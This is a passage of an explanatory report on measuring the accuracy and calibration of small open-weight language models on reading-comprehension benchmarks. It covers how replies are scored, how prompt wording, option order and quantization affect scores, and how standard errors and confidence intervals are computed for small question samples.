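# Accuracy and calibration of small open-weight language models on reading-comprehension questions: what a few hundred questions can show

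## Small models, reading-comprehension questions and question samples

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that a developer sets by training the program on a very large body of writing. Some developers publish these numbers, also called weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The best-known families of open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral AI's models. All three include models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In this report, a small model has roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters.

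People choosing between small models usually test them, often on reading comprehension. The model receives a passage, from a few sentences to about a page long, and a question about it. Its accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Many testers stop after a few hundred questions and then rank models whose accuracies differ by a few percentage points. Whether such a short test can support that ranking is partly a statistical question.

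### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks or single letters. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then adds one token to the text, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and repeats the process.

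A model needs only one step to answer a multiple-choice question. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models a question with lettered options, took the scores of the option letters at the point where the answer should begin, and applied the softmax to those letters alone. If a model's scores were 2 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, for example, the softmax would give letter probabilities of 0.11 for A, 0.83 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.02 for D. The model's answer would be B, and a tester could use 0.83 as its model confidence, meaning the model's own probability that the answer is right. The softmax does not guarantee calibration, which would require answers with a model confidence of 0.83 to be right 83% of the time.

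### Base and instruction-tuned models

Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may well write another exam question, because exam papers list questions one after another. To make a model that answers, developers train the base model further on requests paired with suitable replies, and usually also reward it for replies that people or other programs rate highly. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Some developers now also offer a reasoning version, which writes out its working, often at length, before answering.

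Meta adds "Instruct" to the names of its instruction-tuned models, so "Llama-3.1-8B" is the base model. Qwen's recent releases use the plain name for the model that has had the further training. Qwen's download page for "Qwen3.5-4B" confirms this for that model. A tester who picks the plain name from each family will compare a base model with an instruction-tuned one.

### The models in use in late 2026

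| Family | Model | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 23 July 2024 |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 | 1 and 3 | 25 September 2024 |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 | 3, 8 and 14 | 2 December 2025 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 | 2 March 2026 |

The dates for the Llama models come from Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024) and *Llama 3.2* (2024), those for Ministral 3 from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and those for the Qwen models from Qwen's release log for its open models. The 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 (B for billion parameters) handle only text, but an 11B version also accepts images.

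None of these models is very new, because the developers' recent open releases have mostly been bigger. Every model in Qwen's log after March 2026 has at least 27 billion parameters. The first open model of the next generation, Qwen4, came out on 4 December 2026 with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. Alibaba has promised further small and medium sizes, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Meta has moved to a new family, Muse, and Llama 3.2 seems to be the last Llama release with small models. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes a Muse model with 30 billion parameters, and the open model that Meta released in October has 816 billion, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

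Research papers lag further behind. A study takes months to run and publish, and researchers like to use the same models as earlier studies so that they can compare results. Ye and colleagues worked with Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the first Qwen series, among others. Much later work uses the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that were current in 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral AI's *Models* dates Mistral 7B to 27 September 2023, and Meta (2024) released Llama 3 8B on 18 April 2024. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* now lists Mistral 7B among the deprecated and retired models, along with the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo and the first Ministral 8B, both from 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-8B* ranked that model 197th of 237 on the index. It had ranked 30th of 67 on the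 day it came out.

Old open weights still run, so anyone can repeat a 2024 experiment on the same model. This is seldom possible with a model that a company serves only from its own computers. But an accuracy measured on a 2024 model may not hold for newer models.

### Why people test small models so often

Much of the reason is memory. At the usual two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces this to 4 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Running a model takes more memory than its weights alone. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 (14B)* lists about 93 gigabytes at 16 bits and 24 at 4 bits, though the weights need only 28 and 7. The difference is presumably working memory for very long inputs, which short passages don't need. A laptop is enough for the smallest models. VentureBeat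 quoted a developer who ran small Qwen3.5 models on a MacBook Air.

Small models are also cheap to run on a provider's servers. When Mistral AI launched the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, it charged 15 cents per million tokens for both input and output. If a passage, its question and a brief answer come to 500 tokens, 300 questions cost a little over two cents.

Some testers care more about privacy than price. A hospital or law firm can write questions about its own documents and compare five models on them while keeping the documents on site. Testers who run a model themselves can also inspect every next-token probability, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model decides how many of these probabilities its customers can see. NVIDIA, which makes many of these graphics cards, recommends Llama 3.1 8B both to researchers benchmarking new training techniques and to hobbyists with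 consumer hardware.

### The questions

Reading-comprehension datasets differ mainly in the kind of answer they ask for. One invented passage can serve to illustrate four kinds:

*The ferry left the quay at nine with 42 passengers. Fog stopped it at the harbour mouth for an hour, and 5 passengers went back ashore in the pilot's boat. Ines, whose sister was getting married at noon, stayed on deck and kept looking at her watch.*

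**Multiple choice.** Why did Ines keep looking at her watch? (A) She was timing the fog signals. (B) She was afraid of missing the wedding. (C) The watch had stopped. (D) She wanted to go back ashore. The answer is B, which the passage implies but doesn't state. The questions in RACE, CosmosQA and Belebele also have four options. RACE (Lai et al., 2017) takes its questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils. CosmosQA (Huang et al., 2019) uses everyday stories from personal blogs, and its questions are mostly about causes and consequences that the writer left unstated. Belebele (Bandarkar et al., 2023) has the same 900 questions in 122 languages and language variants, so a tester can compare a model's accuracy in English and Swahili.

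Some reading-comprehension questions have yes-or-no answers, such as "Did anyone leave the ferry before it reached the open sea?" In BoolQ (2019), Clark and colleagues paired questions of this kind that people had typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia.

**Span-copying questions** are answered with a run of words from the passage. For example, the answer to "What stopped the ferry?" might be "Fog". Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD (2016) from questions of this kind, which crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. A second version, from 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer.

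Some reading-comprehension questions require counting or arithmetic. To answer "How many passengers were on board when the fog lifted?", for example, the reader must find 42 and 5 in the passage and subtract to get 37, which the passage doesn't state. Dua and colleagues wrote DROP (2019) to require such steps, often using reports of American football games because they contain many numbers.

Most of these datasets are split into training, development and test sets. For some, the test answers have not been published, so testers use the development set instead. The last column below gives the size of the set that testers normally use.

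| Dataset | Kind of answer | Questions in all | Passages in all | Questions normally scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | multiple choice | 97,687 | 27,933 | 4,934 |
| CosmosQA | multiple choice | about 35,600 | about 22,000 | about 3,000 |
| Belebele (each language) | multiple choice | 900 | 488 | 900 |
| BoolQ | yes or no | 15,942 | one with each question | 3,270 |
| SQuAD (first version) | span | 107,785 | 23,215 | 10,570 |
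| DROP | number, span or date | 96,567 | 6,735 | 9,536 |

The number of passages in a sample matters as much as the number of questions. DROP's 9,536 development questions cover 582 passages, about 16 questions to a passage, and a model that misreads one passage will probably miss several questions. The first 300 questions in the DROP file cover about 18 passages, whereas 300 BoolQ questions cover close to 300.

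Tests that use the same dataset can also differ. Ye and colleagues took their 10,000 CosmosQA questions from the training and development sets, because the test set's answers are not public. They also added two options to every question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which lowered the expected accuracy of random guessing from one in four to one in six.

### Why testers stop at a few hundred

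The full benchmark is all the questions in a published test set. The question sample is the subset on which someone tests a model, often between 100 and 500 questions. Such small samples look odd given the prices above, because one pass through all 4,934 RACE test questions, at 500 tokens each, would cost about 37 cents with the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3.

Repeated prompting greatly increases the computation a study needs. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) used only 250 questions from each of seven scientific and mathematical datasets. It had models reason about each of the four options separately and repeated every prompt ten times, so 250 multiple-choice questions produced 10,000 replies from each model. With up to 20 models, the study collected 685,000 replies. The same procedure on the RACE test set would need 197,360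 replies from every model. Reasoning also makes each reply longer. On the hardest dataset, the reasoning models wrote more than 4,000 tokens per reply on average, while a bare option letter takes one.

Other testers are short of questions, people or time. The law firm with its own documents has only as many questions as its staff had time to write. If a person must read each free-text reply, testing five models on 300 questions means marking 1,500 replies. A developer who tries a dozen wordings of a prompt in an afternoon wants each trial to finish in minutes.

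These are decent reasons to use a small question sample, but they don't apply to every test that uses one. When the tester reads off a single letter probability per question, as Ye and colleagues did on 10,000 questions for each of five tasks, a small model can get through thousands of questions in one sitting, and testers who stop at 300 do so mostly out of habit.

### An invented example

Suppose that a tester draws 300 multiple-choice questions at random from a much larger benchmark and gives them to two small instruction-tuned models, A and B. Both the models and the results are invented. Model A answers 240 questions correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Model B answers 231 correctly, or 77%. Question by question, the results fall out like this:

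| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| **A wrong** | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| **Total** | 231 | 69 | 300 |

Most leaderboards would show only the scores, 80% and 77%, and rank A first. The table also shows that the two models were both right or both wrong on 249 of the 300 questions, so the three-point difference comes entirely from the other 51. Only A was right on 30 of these, and only the other model was right on 21.

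The tester wants to know each model's accuracy on the whole benchmark and whether its confidence matches how often it is right. The tester estimates accuracy from a sample of 300 questions. A different sample would have given different scores, and the standard error measures how different they would typically be. If A gives 100 of its answers a model confidence of 0.9, about 90 of those answers should be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether they are, because a model with 80% accuracy could get 90 of those 100 right, or only 75.

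## How a model's reply is marked right or wrong

A program would normally award the 600 marks behind the two invented scores, 80% and 77%. Before it can compare a reply with the answer key, the program has to build a prompt, run the model and identify the option given in the reply. Testers do each of these steps differently, and their choices can change a small model's score by far more than three percentage points.

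### From prompt to mark

To ask a model why Ines kept looking at her watch, the program first assembles a prompt. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used a typical layout, which starts with an instruction to choose the correct answer based on the text. The passage, the question and four lettered options follow, and the last line is an instruction to respond only with the letter.

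For an instruction-tuned model, the program wraps all this in a chat template. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the model's turn. Each model family has its own markers, and a model works best with the ones used in its training. A base model usually gets the bare text, often with "Answer:" at the end so that it is likely to continue with a letter.

The model might reply "B", copy out the whole option, or write two sentences about the passage that end in "so the answer is B". The marking program has to extract a letter from any of these, and many testers use search patterns to do it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five, which its program tries in order. One looks for "the answer is" followed by a letter, another for a letter and a full stop at the start of a line. A second language model, GPT-4o mini,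 also reads every reply, and the program uses the patterns only if that model returns nothing. Patterns can easily pick out the wrong letter. For example, one that treats capital and small letters alike and takes the first letter after the word "answer" would turn "the answer is B" into I.

Finally, the program compares the letter with the answer key, which can be wrong, and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A reply without a recognisable letter normally gets 0, the same as a wrong answer.

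### Exact match and token F1

Span answers have no letter to look for. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD in two ways that testers still use. Exact match gives a reply 1 if it is identical to the key once the program has removed capitals, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives part marks for shared words (the "tokens" here are whole words). It combines precision, the share of the reply's words that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's words that are in the reply:

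F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is "What stopped the ferry?", the key is "Fog", and a model's reply is "The fog at the harbour mouth." The program removes the full stop and both uses of "the", leaving four words: fog, at, harbour and mouth.

 

If the answer key is "fog" and a model gives a four-word reply that includes "fog" and that a person would mark right, exact match still scores it 0. F1, which measures word overlap, gives partial credit. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4. The reply "No fog" is wrong but gets a higher F1, 0.67, because it has only one word that isn't in the key.

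*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) used a language model as a judge, instead of exact match, to decide whether each reply agreed with the key. For every type of answer except dates, the judge accepted more than half of the replies that had failed exact match. Such judges also make mistakes, and this one was more lenient than human markers when the answer was a person's job.

### Four ways to read a multiple-choice answer

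Testers read multiple-choice answers in four main ways:

- **Most probable letter.** The program takes the option with the highest letter probability, as Ye and colleagues did.
- **Full option text.** The program computes how probable the model finds each option as a piece of text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Long options suffer from this, so some testers use the average per token.
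- **Extracted letter.** The model writes freely, and a pattern or a second model finds the letter.
- **Constrained output.** The software rules out every token except the valid letters. If the model answers at once and the software takes the most probable token, the result is the same as the most probable letter. After a stretch of reasoning it may not be.

The same model can get different marks under different scoring methods. In an invented example, the model's next-token probabilities are 0.12 for A and 0.10 for B, with most of the rest on words such as "She". Comparing the letters' probabilities selects A, but when the model writes freely, it replies "She didn't want to be late for the wedding, so the answer is B." Scoring the text of the options can also give different answers. Suppose the probability per token averages 0.5 for the seven words of option B and 0.4 for the four words of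 option C, "The watch had stopped", with one token per word. The total probabilities are then about 0.5⁷ = 0.008 for B and 0.4⁴ = 0.026 for C, so C has the higher total even though B has the higher average.

| Reading | Option | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | A | wrong |
| Constrained output | A | wrong |
| Extracted letter, first character only | none | wrong |
| Extracted letter, after "the answer is" | B | right |
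| Full option text, total probability | C | wrong |
| Full option text, average per token | B | right |

A model's most probable answer letter can be read in more than one way, because "B" and "B" with a space before it are usually different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, mostly without passages. Using the token with the space raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.7% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 69.4% to 71.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 0.4 points for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Among the larger models, the change moved Qwen2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place.

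### How often the readings disagree

Early instruction-tuned models often wrote one answer while giving another letter the highest probability. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told models to reply to MMLU questions with only a single letter, then compared the written answer with the most probable letter. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 10.2% for Mistral 7B. Llama scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on letter probabilities, while Mistral's two scores were 0.4 points apart. For Google's Gemma 7B, *Look at the Text* (2024) reported 50.8% on written answers and 30.2% on letter probabilities.

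Somewhat newer models have the same trouble. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked how often the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid letter at all. It was for 85.9% of questions with Qwen2 7B, but for only 9.5% with Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried two repairs. One added a request to answer only with one of the options to the prompt. The other, prefilling, started the model's reply for it with a fixed phrase ending in "my answer is:", which makes a letter much more likely to come next but doesn't guarantee one. With prefilling, the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid letter for 99.3% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 61.9% with Mistral Nemo 12B. Their results on RACE, in percent, bear directly on reading comprehension:

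| Model | Most probable letter | With added request | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 87.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 84.7 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 82.7 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.5 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 86.5 | 72.3 | 87.3 |

Qwen2 leads Llama by 8.9 points in the first column and 3.5 in the last. Gemma 2 scores far below Llama without help but above it with prefilling. The added request raised Gemma 2's score by 36.7 points and lowered the score of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, by 14.2.

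The softmax over the letters hides such failures because it rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, however small they were. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a RACE question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 items, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter, and the five numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a million billion. Rescaling their probabilities still produced a normal-looking forecast. On a larger set of passages, such forecasts from three Qwen3 models did no better than chance. Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the permitted answers' probabilities before rescaling and treating a total below one half as a warning.

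The same Qwen3 models gave consistent results with an ordinary prompt, when they answered 240 RACE questions from short notes about the passages. The letter tokens with and without a space gave the same option on 96% to 98% of questions, and the reading without the space matched the written answer wherever the program could extract one.

Base models need more care because they often give the answer letters little probability. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts, each with three worked examples, on 25,316 questions, using models mostly above 14 billion parameters. With detailed instructions, instruction-tuned models gave the four letters a combined probability of 0.99 on average, and base models gave them 0.24. With a plain layout ending in "The correct answer is", the averages were 0.36 for instruction-tuned models and 0.59 for base models. When the answer had to go between special tags,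 base models gave the letters 0.16. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, no valid letter appeared among the 20 most probable tokens on any question under any prompt. Constrained output made this model return a letter every time, but Müller and colleagues left it out of their calibration results because a forced letter is poor evidence that a model has understood the task.

Reasoning models raise a different problem, because a long reply may mention several options before it settles on one. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to the MMLU replies of five such models. Under a rule that accepted only phrases like "answer is X", Qwen3-8B beat both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. A looser rule that also accepted "X is the answer" put the 14B model first and the 8B model last of the three. The researchers then showed each model its own reasoning,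 added "Answer:" and had it answer again. Scores were 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than under the best rule for each model, and the three Qwen models ranked by size. That ranking is plausible but doesn't prove the marks right. The second answer also agreed with human readers much more often than the extracted one did on 300 replies where the methods disagreed, which is better evidence.

Some replies contain no final answer to extract. In Jo and colleagues' study, between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies reached the 4,096-token limit with the reasoning unfinished, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself.

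### Changes to the prompt

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked four small open-weight models the same questions using 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% when the program compared option probabilities. When a judge model read the written replies instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was only 0.5 points, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was 1.0. The ranking of the four models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

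Hua and colleagues conclude that most of the sensitivity to wording comes from the marking. The RACE results above fit that view, but marking doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation reached only 0.50 even with a judge. Human markers also checked Gemma 2's replies to 50 ARC questions and found that 14% of the questions changed between right and wrong depending on the prompt, which can happen even when the overall score stays steady.

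**Layout and worked examples.** *Mind the Gap* tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, changing one part of the prompt at a time. Putting the options before the question cut accuracy from 63.9% to 48.0%. Labeling the options with numbers instead of letters lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and adding five worked examples raised it by 1.9 points. In reading comprehension, each example includes its own passage, so five examples make the prompt roughly six times as long.

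Reordering the options can change a model's answer. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked 1,140 MMLU questions with the options rotated through all four positions. Llama 3.1 8B did not choose the same option every time on 54.7% of the questions, and Qwen2.5 7B on 31.2%. On ARC-Challenge the figures were 30.0% and 14.2%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tried eight orders on even smaller models and found changed answers on 77% of questions for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 55% for one with 1.7 billion.

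The effect on the score is smaller than these figures make it look, because a new order turns some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama's average score over reordered options was within 0.6 points of its score with the original order. The risk of a misleading score is greater when a model favours one position and the correct answers in the question sample are spread unevenly among the letters.

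If a long passage makes the prompt too long for the model or program, the software may cut it. A cut at the start can remove the instruction and the sentence containing the answer, and a cut at the end can remove the question. If the software cuts 5% of the prompts, and accuracy on those questions drops from 80% to 40%, the overall score falls by 2 percentage points. Since models have different limits, the cut may affect only one of two models being compared. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem on NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, by excluding models that couldn't process the text.

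In Hanna and Feng's test, asking for reasoning before the answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 6.5 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by 1.0, so Qwen's lead shrank from 15.2 points to 9.7. Reasoning can also hurt very small models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and reasoning lowered the scores of those below 2 billion parameters by 10.1 points on sentence understanding and 23.5 on vocabulary. The program could also extract an answer from a smaller share of replies.

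### Compressed weights and repeated runs

Storing weights in fewer bits rounds them off. Rounding to 8 bits seems to reduce accuracy very little. *Bits or permutations?* measured losses of 0.7 and 0.4 points for its two models. At 4 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 14.3 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 5.6. Larger models lose less. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 31,275 questions and found a loss of 0.36 or 0.95 points at 4 bits, depending on the format.

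Besides a model's size, the numerical precision at which it runs can also affect its accuracy. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and found negligible losses at 8 bits, but substantial losses at 4 bits that varied from model to model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) mostly found losses of 1% to 4%, but a few were much larger, including one of 17% at 8 bits. Testers who use a provider's servers may not know what precision the model runs at. Hanna and Feng, for example, could find no record of the precision their provider used for Qwen.

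More answers can also change than a small drop in accuracy suggests. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the two 4-bit versions changed 3.5% and 4.6% of the answers. On 300 questions, that would be 10 to 14 answers.

Two runs with the same weights and prompt can also differ. One cause is random sampling of tokens, which testers can switch off by always taking the most probable token. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also names hardware. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with the software, the graphics card or the number of requests being handled at once. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and in a long piece of reasoning one changed token can alter everything after it. The effect on short answers is small. When *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*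 ran the 16-bit model on other software, 99.8% of the answers stayed the same and accuracy moved by 0.01 points.

### Why more questions don't help

If a model's accuracy on the full benchmark, averaged over all sensible prompts, is 80%, and the tester's prompt lowers it by 2 points, the score will be around 78% on 300 questions and very close to 78% on 30,000. More questions reduce the chance error from which questions were picked, but they don't remove the effects of the prompt, the extraction rule or the compressed weights, which are the same for every question. The effect of random token sampling does average out, because tokens are sampled separately for each question.

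Using the same procedure for every model doesn't make the comparison fair either. Developers train their models on different chat templates and styles of reply, so a rule that works for one family can fail for another, as happened with Llama and Qwen2 on RACE. In the invented example, A has 240 right answers and leads B by nine. If the program had missed the letter in ten of B's correct replies, B would really have 241.

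### Fixing the prompt or averaging over several

The easiest remedy is to use one prompt and one way of reading the answer from the reply for all models, and to publish both. Others can then repeat the test, though the prompt may still favour one family. Choosing a prompt for each model seems fairer, although the winning score is partly luck if the tester chooses by accuracy on the same questions. Müller and colleagues chose their prompt by how much probability the model gave to valid letters, which needs no answer key. Prefilling takes almost no effort, and reading the replies in which the program found no letter takes little time if there are few of them.

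Averaging scores over several prompts further reduces the effect of the choice of prompt. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over four independently drawn prompts has a standard deviation of half a point. Averaging can't remove an error that all the prompts share, such as a bad extraction rule. Testers can also combine results from several orders of the answer options. Hanna and Feng took a majority vote over four orders, which raised Llama's score by 2.8 points and Qwen's by 0.9 but required four requests per question instead of one.

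Asking 300 questions with each combination of three prompts and four orders produces 3,600 replies per model. At the Ministral 3 prices given earlier, these cost about 27 cents if the answers are brief and about 81 cents if each reply includes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Both are cheap, but a law firm whose staff mark every reply by hand would have twelve times as many replies to read as with one prompt and one order.

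## Sampling error in one model's score

Even if the program marks every reply correctly, model A's 80% contains some chance error because it depends on which 300 questions were drawn. A short formula gives the typical size of this error, but the tester first has to decide what the score is meant to estimate.

### The full benchmark or all questions of that kind

A tester may want the score A would get on the full benchmark, perhaps to compare it with a published figure. More often the tester wants to know how well A answers questions of that kind, including questions nobody has written yet. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

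RACE-H, the part of the RACE test set that comes from senior high school exams, has 3,498 questions. A tester who runs all of them knows A's benchmark accuracy exactly, apart from any randomness in A's answers. Generalized accuracy remains uncertain, because the teachers who set the exams could have written different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The RACE questions weren't actually drawn at random, but this assumption lets the tester calculate how much the score would vary with other questions like these. The calculation doesn't extend to different kinds of text, such as a law firm's contracts.

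Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose A's true accuracy is p. Its mark on a randomly drawn question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average mark is p. The variance of the mark is its average squared distance from p:

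p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the marks on different questions are independent, their variances add up, and the total of n marks has variance np(1 − p). The score is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The tester doesn't know p, so they use the observed score instead. For model A, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/300) = 0.0231, or 2.3 points. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, or from 75.5% to 84.5% for A.

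| Questions | Standard error at 80% accuracy (points) | Simple 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 72.2 to 87.8 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 74.5 to 85.5 |
| 300 | 2.3 | 75.5 to 84.5 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 76.5 to 83.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.5 to 82.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | 78.6 to 81.4 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. It also depends on the model's accuracy and is largest when the model gets half the questions right. With 300 questions, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 1.3 points at 95%.

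The formula works only for marks of 0 or 1. Token F1 gives fractions, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n. If 300 F1 marks average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.7 points. According to Miller, Meta's technical report on Llama 3 also applied the right-or-wrong formula to F1 scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

If benchmark accuracy is the target, the standard error is a little too large as it stands. A sample of 300 questions already contains part of the benchmark, and only the rest is unknown. For n questions drawn at random, without repeats, from a benchmark of N, the finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by

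√((N − n)/(N − 1))

For 300 of RACE-H's 3,498 questions, the correction factor is √(3,198/3,497), or about 0.96, and A's standard error falls from 2.3 to 2.2 points. For 300 of the 900 Belebele questions in one language, the factor is 0.82 and the error falls to 1.9 points. When the sample includes every question, the factor is zero, and so is the standard error if the model would give the same answers when asked again. The correction doesn't apply to generalized accuracy, because the number of possible questions is unlimited.

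### Five kinds of interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals should contain the true accuracy for 95% of question samples. The procedure's coverage is the actual percentage, which can be lower. Statisticians have proposed many procedures for proportions such as accuracy.

The **normal approximation** gives the simple interval in the table above. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that scores from large samples follow a bell curve around the true accuracy, with about 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors. However, the standard error is estimated from the observed score, so a lucky score distorts both. The score is too high, and if the model's true accuracy is above one half, the estimated standard error is too small. If the model answers all 300 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%,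 even though the true accuracy could be lower.

**The Wilson interval** avoids this by working from the other direction. It contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is the one that this possible accuracy would produce. With p̂ for the observed score and z for 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

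The Wilson interval for model A runs from 75.1% to 84.1%, with both ends slightly closer to 50% than under the normal approximation. For a model that answers all 300 questions correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 98.7% to 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities for the count of right answers instead of the bell curve. A's lower end is the accuracy at which the probability of 240 or more right answers is 2.5%, and its upper end is the accuracy at which the probability of 240 or fewer is 2.5%. Coverage is never below 95% but is usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative".

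The **bootstrap** draws 300 marks at random from model A's 300 marks, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages them. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This is useful for complicated statistics that have no formula for the standard error. For a plain average of right and wrong marks, it has much the same faults as the normal approximation, because it too uses the observed score in place of the true one.

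A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a distribution of belief about A's accuracy before the test. With a uniform prior, all accuracies from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After 240 right and 60 wrong answers, the updated belief, called the posterior, is a Beta distribution whose height at p is proportional to p²⁴⁰(1 − p)⁶⁰. The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval. Given the prior, A's accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, an interpretation many people wrongly apply to confidence intervals.

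| Method | 95% interval for 240 right out of 300 (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 75.5 to 84.5 |
| Wilson | 75.1 to 84.1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 75.0 to 84.4 |
| Bootstrap | about 75.3 to 84.3 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 75.1 to 84.1 |

Testers without statistical software can get close to the Wilson interval by adding two right and two wrong answers to the data and using the simple formula. For A, this gives 242 right out of 304 and an interval of 75.1% to 84.1%, which matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place. Brown and colleagues recommend a general version of this method for samples above 40, where it gives nearly the same results as the Wilson interval.

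### How much the choice of interval matters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), argue against using the simple interval for small tests. They simulated 100 models, drawing each one's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1. For each model they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. For every test they computed several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the model's true accuracy. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

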